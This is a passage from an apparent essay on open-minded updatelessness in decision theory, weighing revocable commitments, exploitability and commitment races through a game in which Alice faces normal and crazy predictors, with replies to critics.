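The unexploitable version does no better here than closed-mindedness, because a normal predictor could exploit any change of policy. It would do better where no adversary profits from the change. No version can always be both optimal by the revised prior and unexploitable. The authors prefer the first property, and they seem right in this example, because Alice avoids a loss of 10 in half the cases by accepting a loss of 1 in the other half. If she thought that only one predictor in 20 was crazy, all three versions would dare, losing 0.5 on average.

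### Whether a revocable commitment still deters

A commitment deters rivals because they can't expect the agent to abandon it. In a comment on the post that introduced open-mindedness, a reader objects that any way of revoking a commitment therefore gives up value. In the earlier game, a rival that would have yielded to a driver without a steering wheel might instead tell an open-minded driver about rivals that hate bullying. If the driver then drops its commitment and both swerve, the driver gets 3 instead of 4. If the rival commits instead of swerving, the driver gets 1.

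The paper replies that an open-minded agent loses nothing in expectation, judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, and thought them as common as normal ones, she would also have been willing to swerve, and normal predictors would have dared against her too. Open-mindedness therefore leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. The paper treats open-mindedness as a form of deference, in which an agent that knows it hasn't thought of everything leaves the decision to a later self that has thought of more.

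Their reply holds only if the revised prior is good. Suppose 2% of predictors are crazy, but Alice is so startled when the predictor dares that she raises her estimate to 50%. She swerves and loses 1 every time, while a closed-minded Alice loses only 0.2 on average. An agent that revises its prior during a conflict may be especially likely to make this mistake, because its adversary chooses what it thinks about.

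Kokotajlo, commenting on *Open-minded updatelessness*, suspects that the race to commit will start again. Agents could commit to strategies nobody had thought of, expecting open-minded rivals to revise their priors and give way. The authors reply that an open-minded agent gives others a reason to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to know about from the start. But such an agent would also have wanted to know how many rivals adopt these strategies only because agents like it give way.

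An open-minded agent can allow for this if, under its prior, the number of committed rivals depends on its own policy. Suppose half of all predictors would commit to daring if they expected Alice to swerve, but only 5% would if they expected her to dare. Daring regardless is then worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5, and being willing to swerve is worth −1. If Alice understood this, she would keep daring after she became aware of crazy predictors. But to resist this kind of pressure, she has to estimate how her rivals would behave if she had a different policy, which a new agent is poorly placed to do.

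The authors also accept that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded. It could find that constant revision takes too much computing power, or fear that it will come to hold beliefs or values it now rejects. It might also find that others respond better to a fixed policy, for instance because they can simulate it more easily. With this last reason, the authors largely concede the point about deterrence, since an open-minded agent may still decide to throw out its steering wheel.

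Soto concludes that open-mindedness helps identify which partial commitments look safe given what we know now, but doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and being hard to exploit. One defender answers that the theory already accounts for this trade-off. If the agent knows of specific, strong enough reasons why staying open-minded would be harmful, then under the theory it should stop. If it knows of none, it has no good grounds for expecting harm. This defends open-mindedness as a standard for judging choices, but a new agent may think of the advantages of deterrence before it thinks of the rivals that would make a fixed policy disastrous. Locking its policy would then look best given everything it is aware of, and it couldn't reconsider when those rivals occurred to it.
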